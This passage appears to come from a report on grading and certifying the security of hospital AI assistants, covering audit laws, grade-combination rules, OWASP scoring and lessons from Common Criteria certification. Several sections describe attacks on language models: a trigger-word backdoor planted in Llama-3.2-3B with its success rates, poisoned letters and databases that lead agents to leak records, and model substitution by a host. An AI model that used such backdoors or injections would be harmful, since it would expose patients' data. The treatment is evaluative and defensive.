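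Test code and model code can contain secrets too, so the system lets each side black out parts of its code that call only functions from an approved list. The list can include a function that adds numbers, but not one that opens a network connection.

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection. But in this pilot Google owned both the model and the cloud, and the physical attacks published in 2025 and 2026 didn't need the manufacturer's help. An auditor who distrusted Google would therefore have had more confidence in a machine on someone else's premises.

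The processing overhead on graphics chips looks manageable. Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 figure of below 5%, which they did not measure in the pilot. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that protection reduced throughput by 11.5% to 20.2% when several requests ran at once. On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that software and configuration changes removed most of the overhead. Even a 20% loss matters little for an occasional audit, but it matters more if the hospital wants every summary to come from protected hardware.

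Microsoft already sells such a service. Customers can check its public list of approved models, software and standing instructions against an attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar design for public bodies that use AI to assess grant applications.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware. In *zkLLMPoT*, the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the model's score. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, generating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds, counting only the operations the benchmark covered, and checking it took less than half a second. None of the four vendors *Beyond Training* (2026) examined offers zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers.

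Auditors can apply the same order of events to logs with almost no extra work. If the vendor hands over the day's final hash before the auditor picks which entries to inspect, the vendor can't rewrite damaging entries after learning which ones were picked.

### Who may audit under the new rules?

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. According to WSGR Data Advisor, developers must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of their published documents.

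The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

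The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties to manage catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An assistant's failure to mention one patient's allergy doesn't meet that definition. The bill doesn't require a particular assurance level, so two audits could satisfy it while differing greatly in depth.

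California has chosen to regulate the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises a law, enacted in September, that creates a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors can sell or conduct the audits it covers. They can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Earlier versions of the bill would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but the final version dropped this. The summary mentions fees and rules on independence but no test of competence, so buyers shouldn't treat registration as proof of skill. CIO Dive reports that on the same day Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion bill, SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

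At the federal level, Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement of 29 September that combines internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator without breaking the agreement.

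### Applying the illustrative grades

The illustrative four-grade scale could apply to the claim "For every summary and message, an outsider can establish which version of the assistant produced it, from what input and with whose approval." This claim needs separate evidence for the records and for the outsider's access to them.

| Grade | Evidence about records | Evidence about access |
|---|---|---|
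| 1 | The vendor describes what it logs | The vendor promises to cooperate with investigators |
| 2 | The vendor stages incidents and checks that its logs explain them | The vendor rehearses an audit with its own staff as the auditors |
| 3 | Outsiders who know the design spend a stated number of hours trying to alter entries or act without leaving one | Outsiders choose which entries to inspect and compare them with the hospital's own records |
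| 4 | Every action passes through a gateway that logs it first, the hospital receives regular hashes, and an outside reviewer confirms the design | The system automatically gives the hospital its own copy of the records, and an outside reviewer confirms that the vendor can't withhold it |

At grade 4, the vendor must also state which actions the gateway covers and how often the hospital receives a hash. If a technician can log in to the server and send a message without going through the gateway, the guarantee doesn't cover that message. If the hospital receives a hash every hour, the guarantee doesn't cover entries made since the last hash until the next one arrives.

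The overall auditability grade should be the lower of the grades for records and access, because a claim of auditability fails if either part fails. A vendor with grade 4 records and grade 1 access would get grade 1. After an accident, a hospital using its system would depend on the vendor's goodwill to see the logs.

A system can have good auditability without ever having been audited, so a buyer should also ask for the date, scope and conclusion of the latest audit.

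## How should four property grades be combined into one class?

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI assistants with published grades on the illustrative scale of evidence. Service A has 3 for robustness, 3 for integrity, 4 for confidentiality and 1 for auditability, while service B has 2 for all four. Outsiders have examined most of A's defences, but for auditability its vendor has only promised to keep logs and cooperate after an accident. B's vendor has tested all four properties itself. Three simple rules for combining the grades don't all give the same answer about which service is better.

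| Rule | Service A | Service B | Preferred service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (3 + 3 + 4 + 1) / 4 = 2.75 | (2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2 | A |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | B |
| Published profile | 3-3-4-1 | 2-2-2-2 | No ranking |

### Averaging the grades

The mean uses all four grades, so a vendor gets credit for any improvement. If an assessor gets one property wrong by one grade, the mean changes by only a quarter of a grade.

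However, the mean lets a good grade make up for a bad one. A's strong protection of conversations raises its average but doesn't help an investigator who can't see the logs. Giving auditability extra weight doesn't easily solve this. If the other three properties share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A only when auditability has more than 4/7 of the total weight, or about 57%.

The mean also treats the grades as quantities, although they only express an order. Grade 4 is stronger evidence than grade 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. The labels 0, 5, 6 and 7 would express the same order as 1, 2, 3 and 4, but with them A's mean is (6 + 6 + 7 + 0) / 4 = 4.75 and B's is 5. B now has the higher mean, although neither service has changed.

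Composite scores are already in use for AI. RiskRubric, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) launched in September 2025, rates models on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. A formula turns the results into a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) uses weights and bases risk scores on impact, likelihood and attack success rates. Unless the formula prevents it, a model with poor privacy could still get a B, so a buyer would also need the six separate results.

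### Multiplying factors

Multiplying the grades doesn't reliably penalize a weak grade more severely, because the ranking still depends on how the grades are numbered. A's grades multiply to 36 and B's to 16, since A's lowest grade is 1 and multiplying by 1 doesn't reduce the product. If the grades ran from 0 to 3, A's product would be 0 and B's would be 1.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a separate project from the AISVS standard, rates how serious a vulnerability is. An earlier formula had a related problem because it multiplied nine AI-specific factors before applying a multiplier for the model's complexity. Nine high scores of 0.8 gave a low result of 0.8⁹, or about 0.13, before the complexity multiplier, and a tenth factor scored at 0.8 would have lowered it further.

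The current formula, in version 0.8, works differently. OWASP starts with a base score from CVSS, the usual 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws, and adds an uplift for what the AI agent can do:

uplift = (10 − base) × (sum of ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

score = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The assessor scores each of the ten factors, which include autonomy, tool access and memory between sessions, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier runs from 0.5 for a theoretical flaw to 1 for one that attackers already exploit. The mitigation factor is 1 if protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong and validated.

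In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee plants false material in the database that a public-relations agent relies on, and the agent leaks internal information. The base score is 5.8, the ten factors add up to 7.5 and the threat multiplier is 0.97. The uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06, so the score with no mitigation is 8.9. The agent's abilities raise a medium-severity flaw almost to the critical band, which starts at 9.

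This formula no longer collapses when there are many factors, but it still lets one consideration offset another. With strong mitigation, even a flaw that scores 10 drops to 6.7, in the medium band. OWASP calls the 0.67 value provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience. According to the security firm Spektion (2026), AIVSS was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026.

The formula also gives little weight to auditability. Opacity, which covers missing logs and untraceable decisions, is one of the ten factors. If the agent in the example became fully traceable, its score would fall only from 8.9 to 8.4. In another example, nobody can investigate an incident because logs are missing, but the base score is just 5.3 because missing logs do little direct damage. The score may measure severity fairly, but the hospital also wants to know whether anyone can check the vendor's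 claims.

OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores across vulnerabilities, because the scores are ordinal, and advises them to compare severity bands instead of decimals. The same caution applies to the AIVSS formula itself, which adds ordinal ratings of "none", "partial" and "full" as though full autonomy were twice partial autonomy.

### Taking the lowest grade

Under the minimum rule, "class 2" means that a service has at least grade 2 on all four properties. A buyer can understand this without knowing any weights, and renaming the grades doesn't change how services rank as long as the grades stay in the same order. The rule also suits security, since an attacker who wants patient records will look for the easiest way in.

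Kim and colleagues use this rule in their method for assessing AI systems, where the stage of the system's life with the worst result sets the overall result. Assessors rate dozens of subcategories, such as data collection and monitoring, from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"), and these ratings determine the result for each stage.

| Worst finding in any stage | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| Assessors lack the access to rate a subcategory | 1 |
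| A subcategory is lagging | 2 |
| A subcategory is basic | 3 |
| Every subcategory is intermediate or better | 4 |

The lowest rating discourages secrecy because a company with a lagging process gets a 2 if it lets the assessors see that process and a 1 if it doesn't. But a buyer can't tell from a rating of 1 whether the system is bad or the company is merely secretive.

The number of ratings makes this rule strict. The report template lists 41 subcategories, each rated for both process and outcome, which gives 82 chances to fail. If each rating had an independent 1% chance of being "lagging", about 56% of systems would have at least one such rating and could score no higher than 2. The ratings probably depend on one another, since a team that is careless about one thing tends to be careless about others. A class based on four grades has fewer chances to fail, though each of those grades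 may itself be the lowest of several.

Kim and colleagues have not tried to show that better-rated processes cause better outcomes, so the case for their rule depends on the incentives it creates.

Taking the minimum discards information, as it does with the separate secrets under confidentiality. A gets the same class as a service with grade 1 on everything. The minimum also makes the class more prone to error than the individual grades. If assessors have an independent 10% chance of grading each of B's properties one step too low, the chance that B's class is too low is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

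A further assumption is that the same number means something comparable on each property. Canada's criteria explicitly rejected this for their service levels. The assumption is more reasonable for the illustrative scale, where grade 2 always means that the provider has run its own tests. But a provider's own test of signatures may be far more reliable than its own search for jailbreaks.

### Publishing the whole profile

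Publishing the grades as a profile, as the Canadian criteria and IEC 62443 do, keeps all the information and lets buyers apply their own priorities. A hospital that must be able to investigate accidents would choose B. A research group that uses the assistant to summarise published papers might not care about logs and would choose A.

Some pairs of profiles can be ranked. If A's auditability rose to grade 2, its profile would be 3-3-4-2, and it would match or beat B on every property. The original pair cannot be ranked this way, because A is ahead on three properties and B is ahead on one.

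Grading four properties on a four-level scale gives 4⁴ = 256 possible profiles. A regulator could manage that many, for example by requiring "at least 2-2-3-2" for services that read medical records. A small clinic without security staff would have more trouble deciding what to require. The scheme's designers could help by defining a few classes, each with a standard set of minimum grades, and printing a system's profile next to its class, as in "class 1 (3-3-4-1)". To choose the minimum grades well, they would need to know how the four properties affect one another.

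### How the properties depend on one another

A robustness result applies to the model that the testers attacked. Suppose, for illustration, that attacks on that model succeed 1% of the time, but the host diverts 10% of requests to a cheaper model, where attacks succeed 40% of the time. The rate for the whole service is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%, nearly five times the published figure. A grade 3 for robustness is therefore worth less when output integrity rests only on the vendor's word.

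Output integrity depends on confidentiality, because signatures and attestations require secret keys. Anyone who steals the key can sign false summaries that the ward's software will accept. Confidentiality depends on robustness whenever a letter containing malicious instructions could make the assistant send records out.

The grades for robustness, output integrity and confidentiality all depend to some extent on auditability. An outsider with an ordinary account can sometimes disprove a claim, for instance by getting the assistant to reveal another patient's diagnosis, but confirming a claim usually takes more access. Ordinary requests, however many, can't establish that the vendor's staff cannot read conversations, because the answers would look the same either way.

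The dependence is weaker when a customer can check the evidence directly. If the hospital's software verifies an attestation for each connection and an outside reviewer has already confirmed the design, the hospital doesn't need the vendor's logs to know which model answered.

### Should auditability cap the other grades?

One way to build this dependence into a class is to cap the other grades at one above the auditability grade. A has grade 1 for auditability, so its other grades are capped at 2. B's cap is 3, which leaves its grades unchanged.

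| Service | Original profile | Profile after the cap | Mean after the cap | Minimum after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3-3-4-1 | 2-2-2-1 | 1.75 | 1 |
| B | 2-2-2-2 | 2-2-2-2 | 2 | 2 |
| A, with auditability raised to 2 | 3-3-4-2 | 3-3-3-2 | 2.75 | 2 |

The cap reverses the ranking by mean, so B now ranks higher. It has no effect in a scheme that takes the lowest grade, because that scheme already counts the auditability grade, which is always lower than the cap.

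The last row shows how a vendor could exploit the cap. A's vendor could raise auditability from 1 to 2 just by staging some incidents and rehearsing an audit with its own staff. This would raise all four published grades without any new evidence about robustness, integrity or confidentiality.

The cap can also penalise good design. A service might run attested software, let outsiders confirm that its staff can't read conversations, and delete each letter as soon as it has answered. An investigator could then learn little about a particular summary, so the service might get grade 1 for auditability. The cap would cut its confidentiality grade from 4 to 2, even though the outsiders' evidence is still good and the deletion helps protect patients.

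A more precise rule would restrict only the grades whose evidence relies on the provider's own records. If a provider tests its own filters and keeps no records an outsider could check, a buyer has good reason to discount the result. If an outside team ran the tests, an expiry date on the grade is a more useful restriction, because without reliable logs nobody can tell whether the service has changed since.

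### When one protection weakens another

Improving one property can damage another. The best-studied conflict involves adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it. This makes the model harder to fool but easier to attack by membership inference. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys research on such side effects, mostly in classifiers, and traces them to overfitting, where a model does better on its training data than on new data, and to memorisation of individual records.

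Defending a model's robustness can weaken its confidentiality, and vice versa. Adversarial training teaches a model the right answer for each training record and for altered versions of it. This widens the gap between the model's behaviour on those records and on new ones, which membership inference attacks use to tell whether a record was in the training data. Differential privacy narrows the gap, but it also leaves training records closer to the boundary between two answers, where a smaller change to the input can flip the result.

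*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) claims that a model's training-data privacy comes from the features that attackers can most easily manipulate. If that is correct, removing those features to make the model more robust would also make it less private.

Auditability can conflict with confidentiality in a similar way. Tools that explain a model's answers help auditors, but Duddu and colleagues report that the explanations fit training records better than new records. An attacker who sees the explanations can use this difference to work out which records the model trained on.

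More recent measurements are less consistent. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) tested whether adversarial training helps an attacker infer a hidden trait such as race or sex. On census records, the attack's accuracy for race rose only from about 59% to 61%. On photographs of faces, the results differed by trait, and the training had not made the models very robust, so the experiment was inconclusive.

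The same researchers found signs that adversarial training makes a model easier to copy. On one set of photographs, the copy's agreement with the original rose from 88% to nearly 100% as the training became stronger, although the original also became less accurate. They suggest adversarially trained models may behave more predictably, but want further tests with stronger defences and modern models.

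Some side effects are helpful. Waheed and colleagues also planted a backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model they had adapted to classify sentences. They added a trigger word to some of the 67,349 training sentences so that the model would give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the word appeared. Differential privacy, which they used with two values of ε, also blocked the backdoor when few sentences were poisoned.

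| Poisoned sentences | Attack success without differential privacy | With ε = 8 | With ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Limiting the effect of each sentence suppresses 67 of them, but not thousands that all teach the same thing. A vendor that tested only the first row could claim excellent protection against backdoors, while testing only the last row would lead it to conclude that it had none. The protection also lowered accuracy on ordinary sentences by up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1.

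*One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) looked for side effects in 18 language models, each with a defence for safety, privacy or fairness. Of 97 comparisons on risks the defence did not target, 79 showed a statistically significant change. The risk rose in 42 of these and fell in 37. All 18 models changed on at least one untargeted risk, and 16 got worse on at least one.

Whether safety training improved confidentiality depended on the method as well as its purpose. On the same underlying model, one safety method reduced a measure of privacy risk by 33.5%, while another more than tripled it. An assessor therefore can't tell whether confidentiality has improved just from knowing that a model has had safety training.

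A grading scheme should test all four properties on the same configuration, with every defence switched on. Otherwise a vendor could earn its robustness grade with one version of the model and its confidentiality grade with another, and the profile would describe a service that no customer can buy. If the vendor adds a defence after the tests, the scheme should also require new tests of the other properties, because a change that fixes a jailbreak may create a leak.

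### Detailed logs and patients' privacy

Auditability and confidentiality conflict more over logs than over explanations. OWASP lists poor monitoring of an agent's tools as a risk but also warns that logs can expose confidential information.

Storing less text at the vendor reduces the damage from a leak. Suppose the assistant reads 1,000 letters a day and the vendor keeps full logs for 180 days. A thief who copies the logs gets 180,000 letters. If the vendor deletes the text after 30 days and keeps only hashes from then on, the thief gets 30,000.

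The vendor can also encrypt the entries so that opening them requires both its own key and the hospital's. The vendor's staff then can't browse patients' letters, and the hospital can't read the vendor's code or instructions without permission. But either side can block an investigation by refusing to use its key, so the contract should place a spare key with a third party and say when that party may release it.

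Auditors can answer many questions without reading any letters. Software in a protected hardware area could check the logs and report only whether the declared model wrote all 30,000 summaries, or whether a doctor approved every outgoing message. Auditors would need to review the software first and block questions so narrow that the answers would reveal a single patient's data.

None of these measures removes the conflict completely, because someone will have to read the patient's letter after an accident. A scheme can reward a design that limits who can read the letter and records each time someone does, which would count towards both confidentiality and auditability.

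### Should other properties count?

Each added property makes every assessment more expensive and, under the minimum rule, can lower a service's class. A property should therefore be added only if a service with grade 4 on the existing properties could still fail on the new one, and if assessors can grade the evidence for it separately.

Availability passes both tests. The assistant could leak nothing, resist every injection and log everything correctly, and still be offline when a doctor needs it. An attacker can cause an outage, for instance by tricking an agent into calling a resource-intensive tool in an endless loop, which OWASP describes as a form of denial of service. Evidence of availability can range from a promised uptime to outside stress tests. Hospitals already negotiate uptime in contracts, and doctors can read the letters themselves for an hour if necessary. But for an assistant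 that monitors intensive-care patients, availability should be a fifth property with its own minimum grade.

Limits on an agent's permissions are harder to classify. OWASP puts misuse of tools and violations of access control at the top of its ten risks for agents, and tight permissions reduce the damage from both. But a limit that stops an agent from sending out records after reading a poisoned letter already counts as evidence for robustness, and it also counts towards confidentiality.

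Some permission failures involve no attacker. OWASP gives the example of an agent that misreads an instruction to clear a cache and deletes the whole root directory. None of the four properties covers a mistake like this, so permissions pass the first test. It is less clear that they pass the second, because the list of things an agent may do describes how severe the harm could be. A class should state the permissions as part of the target of evaluation, so that a hospital can see whether "class 3" refers to an assistant that only reads letters or one that can also change prescriptions.

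Supply-chain security fails the first test. In OWASP's example, an attacker slips malicious code into an open-source library that takes over the computer when the agent starts. The harm appears as altered outputs, stolen records, edited logs or a service that stops working, so a separate grade would count the same weakness twice. But tests of the finished service can easily miss malicious code that has not yet activated. Assessors should therefore require a list of outside components for each property from grade 3 upwards, and check where those components came from.

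Reputation, one of the six dimensions in RiskRubric, also fails. A vendor's good reputation may reflect years of careful work or only that no one has discovered any accidents, so the work itself is better evidence.

### Four illustrative classes

The classes below, like the grades they rely on, are illustrative, and no standards body has adopted them. Each cell gives the minimum grade for a property and the reason for it. A service gets the highest class whose four minimums it meets.

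| Class | Robustness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1: buyers need to know which attacks the vendor claims to stop | 1: the vendor has to commit to a named model | 1: a written promise gives the hospital something to enforce | 1: investigators need to know which records exist |
| 2 | 2: published attacks are cheap to run, and so are copies of them | 2: an accidental swap would make the robustness results irrelevant | 2: tests with invented letters can find ordinary leaks before real patients suffer | 2: a staged incident shows whether the logs can explain a real one |
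| 3 | 3: serious attackers adapt to the defences, so testers have to as well | 2: outsiders often have no trusted copy of a closed model for comparison | 3: the vendor's own staff are a possible threat, so they can't be the only testers | 3: outsiders need to inspect the entries that record which model answered |
| 4 | 3: no known method guarantees robustness for open-ended text | 4: each summary needs a verifiable link to the model that the testers examined | 4: the design has to keep staff out even if the vendor's policy changes | 4: the hospital needs records that the vendor can't alter or withhold |

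Two entries are lower than the rest of their row. Class 3 accepts grade 2 for integrity because outside auditors have another chance to notice a substituted model when they examine the logs. Log review is weaker than a direct test, since a dishonest vendor could record the wrong model in the log from the start. Class 4 accepts grade 3 for robustness because no free-text assistant can meet grade 4, so requiring it would leave the class empty. A stricter version could require grade 4 for narrow claims, such as that no letter can make the assistant send records to an outsider.

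These exceptions make the table more lenient than the minimum rule. A service graded 3-2-3-3 reaches class 3 and one graded 3-4-4-4 reaches class 4, although their lowest grades are 2 and 3. The exceptions are also judgements that another designer might reject. A government buyer worried about stolen models would probably add a column for the weights, which a hospital could ignore.

Service B is in class 2 and service A is in class 1. A's vendor could raise it to class 2 by testing its own logs, and to class 3 by letting outsiders inspect them, without changing the model.

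## What carries over from conventional certification, and what does not?

Conventional certification gave buyers and vendors common terms for security, but serious flaws kept appearing in certified products, including some certified at high levels. Some of its problems came from who ran and paid for the evaluations. Others came from the way it describes a product, which suits a hosted AI service even less than it suits a firewall.

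### Why the Orange Book ended

The Orange Book's designers expected vendors to start at class C2, add the label rules needed for B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems that could hold classified data safely. Few vendors got that far. Lipner, who reviewed the criteria before publication, lists 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, counting repeats, only 15 of them at B2 or above.

Few customers wanted the higher classes. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small, and IBM gave its B2 operating system to a consultancy. Commercial buyers did not need the label rules, and a military email system built on them proved almost unusable in a US Navy experiment. By 1987 the government had scaled back its aims and required only C2 for national security systems.

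Vendors and evaluators also disagreed about what the criteria meant. An early draft had named example products for each class, but the final text left them out, so evaluators had only the wording to interpret. An online forum about interpreting the criteria collected more than 2,500 entries. Evaluators began to demand design documents even for C2 and B1, and vendors wrote documents that satisfied the evaluators but didn't guide their own developers. An AI scheme could avoid some of this by publishing worked examples with each grade, such as a test report that just earns grade 3 and one that just misses it.

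The US programme accepted only American vendors, so other countries set up their own schemes, and a company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. The Common Criteria solved that problem. Lipner judged that the Orange Book made vendors more aware of security but that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

### Why the United States dropped assurance levels

Early Common Criteria evaluations required a lot of design documentation. Independent researchers were finding flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products did no better than others. From about 2005, some national authorities began to question the evaluation process. According to Lipner, the Common Criteria members eventually concluded that the detailed examinations brought no benefit and switched to evaluating narrowly specified features with set tests. In 2014 the US authority stated that broad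 evaluations of operating systems didn't improve security enough to justify their cost.

Under exact conformance, the rule that replaced EALs in the United States, a vendor can neither add requirements to the protection profile nor leave any out. A buyer can compare two certified firewalls because both went through the same tests, but can no longer see whether one was examined more deeply, which EALs were meant to show. Patel adds that the search for vulnerabilities under these profiles is modest. Evaluators look up publicly known flaws, test whether they apply, and assume an attacker of only basic potential.

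### Do higher levels go with fewer vulnerabilities?

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) examined all publicly recorded Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 active and 3,725 archived. Their software compared each product's name, vendor and version with the US National Vulnerability Database. When two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% were correct.

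The software linked 362 certified products to at least one known vulnerability. That is about 7% of all certificates, but the true share is probably higher, because the software found a matching product record for only 684 certificates. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified.

The researchers then tested whether products that had undergone stricter evaluation had fewer or milder vulnerabilities during their certificates' lifetimes. They excluded smart cards, whose makers rarely report flaws to the database. The table shows rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1. A negative value means that stricter requirements were associated with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities.

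| Requirement | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall EAL | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Configuration management: scope | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management: capabilities | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |

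A higher EAL therefore barely predicts how many vulnerabilities a product will have, but it is associated with somewhat milder ones. A correlation of −0.28 means that the EAL accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in severity ranks (0.28² ≈ 0.08), so Janovsky and colleagues are generous in calling the severity correlations strong.

The study can't show that stricter evaluation caused the difference. Products with high EALs may be simpler, or fewer researchers may look for flaws in them. The results are still some evidence against the view that detailed examination brings no benefit, because the correlations include requirements for documents and careful development as well as for tests. They modestly support grading evidence in an AI scheme, but not promising buyers that a higher grade means fewer flaws.

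### Who chooses and pays the evaluator?

A government agency examined products under the Orange Book, whereas under the Common Criteria the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, argue that this starts a race to the bottom, because vendors prefer the laboratory that gives them the least trouble. National authorities license the laboratories and could punish lax ones, but Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence.

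They illustrate this with a dispute over digital tachographs, which record how long truck drivers have been at the wheel. British and German officials considered a French design insecure. The French side wrote a protection profile to suit its own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate the design. The British government then had to accept the design or cast doubt on a laboratory it had licensed, and it accepted the design.

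A certificate can even attract bad vendors more than good ones. Anderson and Fuloria cite a 2006 study of TRUSTe, a seal for trustworthy websites, in which sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be malicious as sites chosen at random. Getting the seal was cheaper for dishonest operators than reforming. A certificate is informative only if a good vendor can get it more easily than a bad one. Grade 1 on the illustrative scale fails this test, since a careless AI provider can make a written promise as easily as a careful one. Grade 3 does better, because a weak service will probably have to fix its defences before they can withstand outside attackers.

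In defence of the scheme, Mary Ann Davidson, then Oracle's chief security officer, pointed out in GCN's *In defense of common criteria* (2007) that national authorities, not laboratories, decide whether a product passes, and that they scrutinise laboratories that do poor work. She said vendors choose laboratories for their expertise and cost. Without the scheme, customers would have to rely on each vendor's own claims, and a single evaluation counts in many countries. Oracle sold evaluated products, so she had an interest in the scheme's reputation, but her comparison with unchecked claims is fair. Jonathan Shapiro of Johns Hopkins University, a prominent critic, also told GCN (2007) that the scheme was sound, though not worth its cost.

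The lack of revoked licences is ambiguous too, since an authority may correct a laboratory's work long before it considers closing the laboratory. But Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) report in *How Certification Systems Fail* that laboratories with high standards complained that those standards had lost them business.

Both sides can cite the Ingenico i3300, a shop terminal for card payments. Its makers advertised it as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The relevant protection profile required that tampering with a terminal should cost an attacker at least $25,000. Murdoch and colleagues found that a criminal could cut a small hole in the case and use a paperclip to tap the line that carried unencrypted PINs. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no national authority had reviewed the work, and the banking body behind the evaluation kept both the report and the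 laboratory's name secret. The failure supports Davidson's point that the authority's review matters, but it also shows how easily a vendor can benefit from a scheme's name without completing the process.

Anderson and Fuloria are more hopeful about markets where the buyer bears the loss, such as power companies that buy control systems, because those buyers have reason to demand honest tests. A hospital bears only part of the loss. It may have to pay compensation, but the patient suffers the injury and had no say in which assistant the hospital bought. Patients resemble the bank customers in the payment-card case, who needed the report to contest their bank's claims and couldn't get it. An AI certification scheme should therefore publish its reports and name its testers.

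### Requirements for behaviour that nobody can list

Patel's review of Common Criteria evaluations draws partly on his own work in a US evaluation laboratory between 2019 and 2021. It describes how evaluations fail but does not measure how often they do. He shows that a Common Criteria requirement works well when evaluators can turn it into a list of items to test. If a vendor claims that a router supports twelve encryption methods, the evaluator tests each one and may find that only nine work.

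A language model's behaviour can't be listed in this way. The requirement "The assistant never reveals another patient's diagnosis" covers every letter and question anyone could write, and attackers find new kinds of failure after the requirements are set. Patel considers it an open question what a requirement for a learned component should state and how evaluators would test it.

Much of an AI service is still conventional software. An evaluator can list the tools an assistant may call, the addresses it may write to and the models that may answer. A protection profile for hospital assistants could set exact requirements for these parts and, for the model's output, specify attack tests with a stated budget.

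Testing items one at a time also misses problems that appear only in combination. Patel notes that the standard tests never check how one security setting affects another. An assistant could likewise resist a poisoned letter and a misleading search result when each is tested separately, but fail when the letter tells it which search to run.

Proving that a product refused something for the right reason is harder still. When a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows only that the connection closed. Someone testing an AI assistant has a similar problem when it does not follow instructions hidden in a scanned letter. The model may have resisted them, or the scanner may have missed the faint text, in which case the attack would succeed with a clearer scan. Testers should confirm that the instructions reached the model before they count the attack as a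 failure.

### A certificate for one version of a changing service

A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. When the vendor releases a security patch, the operator must either install it and leave the certified version, or keep the certified version with a known vulnerability. Patel sees a bigger problem with hosted services, because the vendor runs the only copy and can change it at any time, so customers cannot choose to stay on the certified version.

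Evaluations are slow by comparison. Patel estimates that they take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In FCW's *GAO* (2006), a Cisco official said 10 to 18 months was common, while the director of a testing laboratory said testing could take as little as two to four weeks. Davidson gave a figure of about six months for Oracle's database.

AI models change faster. Between February 2024 and June 2026, models that led the research group Epoch AI's capability index reportedly stayed in first place for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change six to eleven times during a 10-to-18-month evaluation. The new leader often comes from another company, so this figure reflects the market more than any single service. But Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after about three months, and a provider can change filters and standing instructions without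 releasing a new model.

### One verdict for uneven testing

Evaluators test most thoroughly where testing is easy. Patel gives the example of a device that both accepts and starts encrypted connections. When the device accepts a connection, the evaluator controls the other end and can vary every detail. Testing tends to be thinner when the device starts the connection, because the evaluator depends on whatever commands the device offers, but the certificate records the same pass for both.

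With an AI service, a buyer would find the gaps in testing harder to guess. Testers might attack a hospital assistant with 300 typed letters in English and five scanned ones in Polish, and a single robustness grade would cover both. The provider should publish the number of separate scenarios for each language, file type and tool. A hospital that receives mostly scanned letters could then see that the grade is weak evidence of robustness in its own work.

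### Expiry dates

An expiry date is the easiest remedy to administer. The EUCC, the EU's version of the Common Criteria, has applied since February 2025 and normally limits certificates to five years. That is far too long for a service that gets a new model every three months, because one certificate would cover about 20 models. Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028, which is closer to the pace of change, but a year still spans several models.

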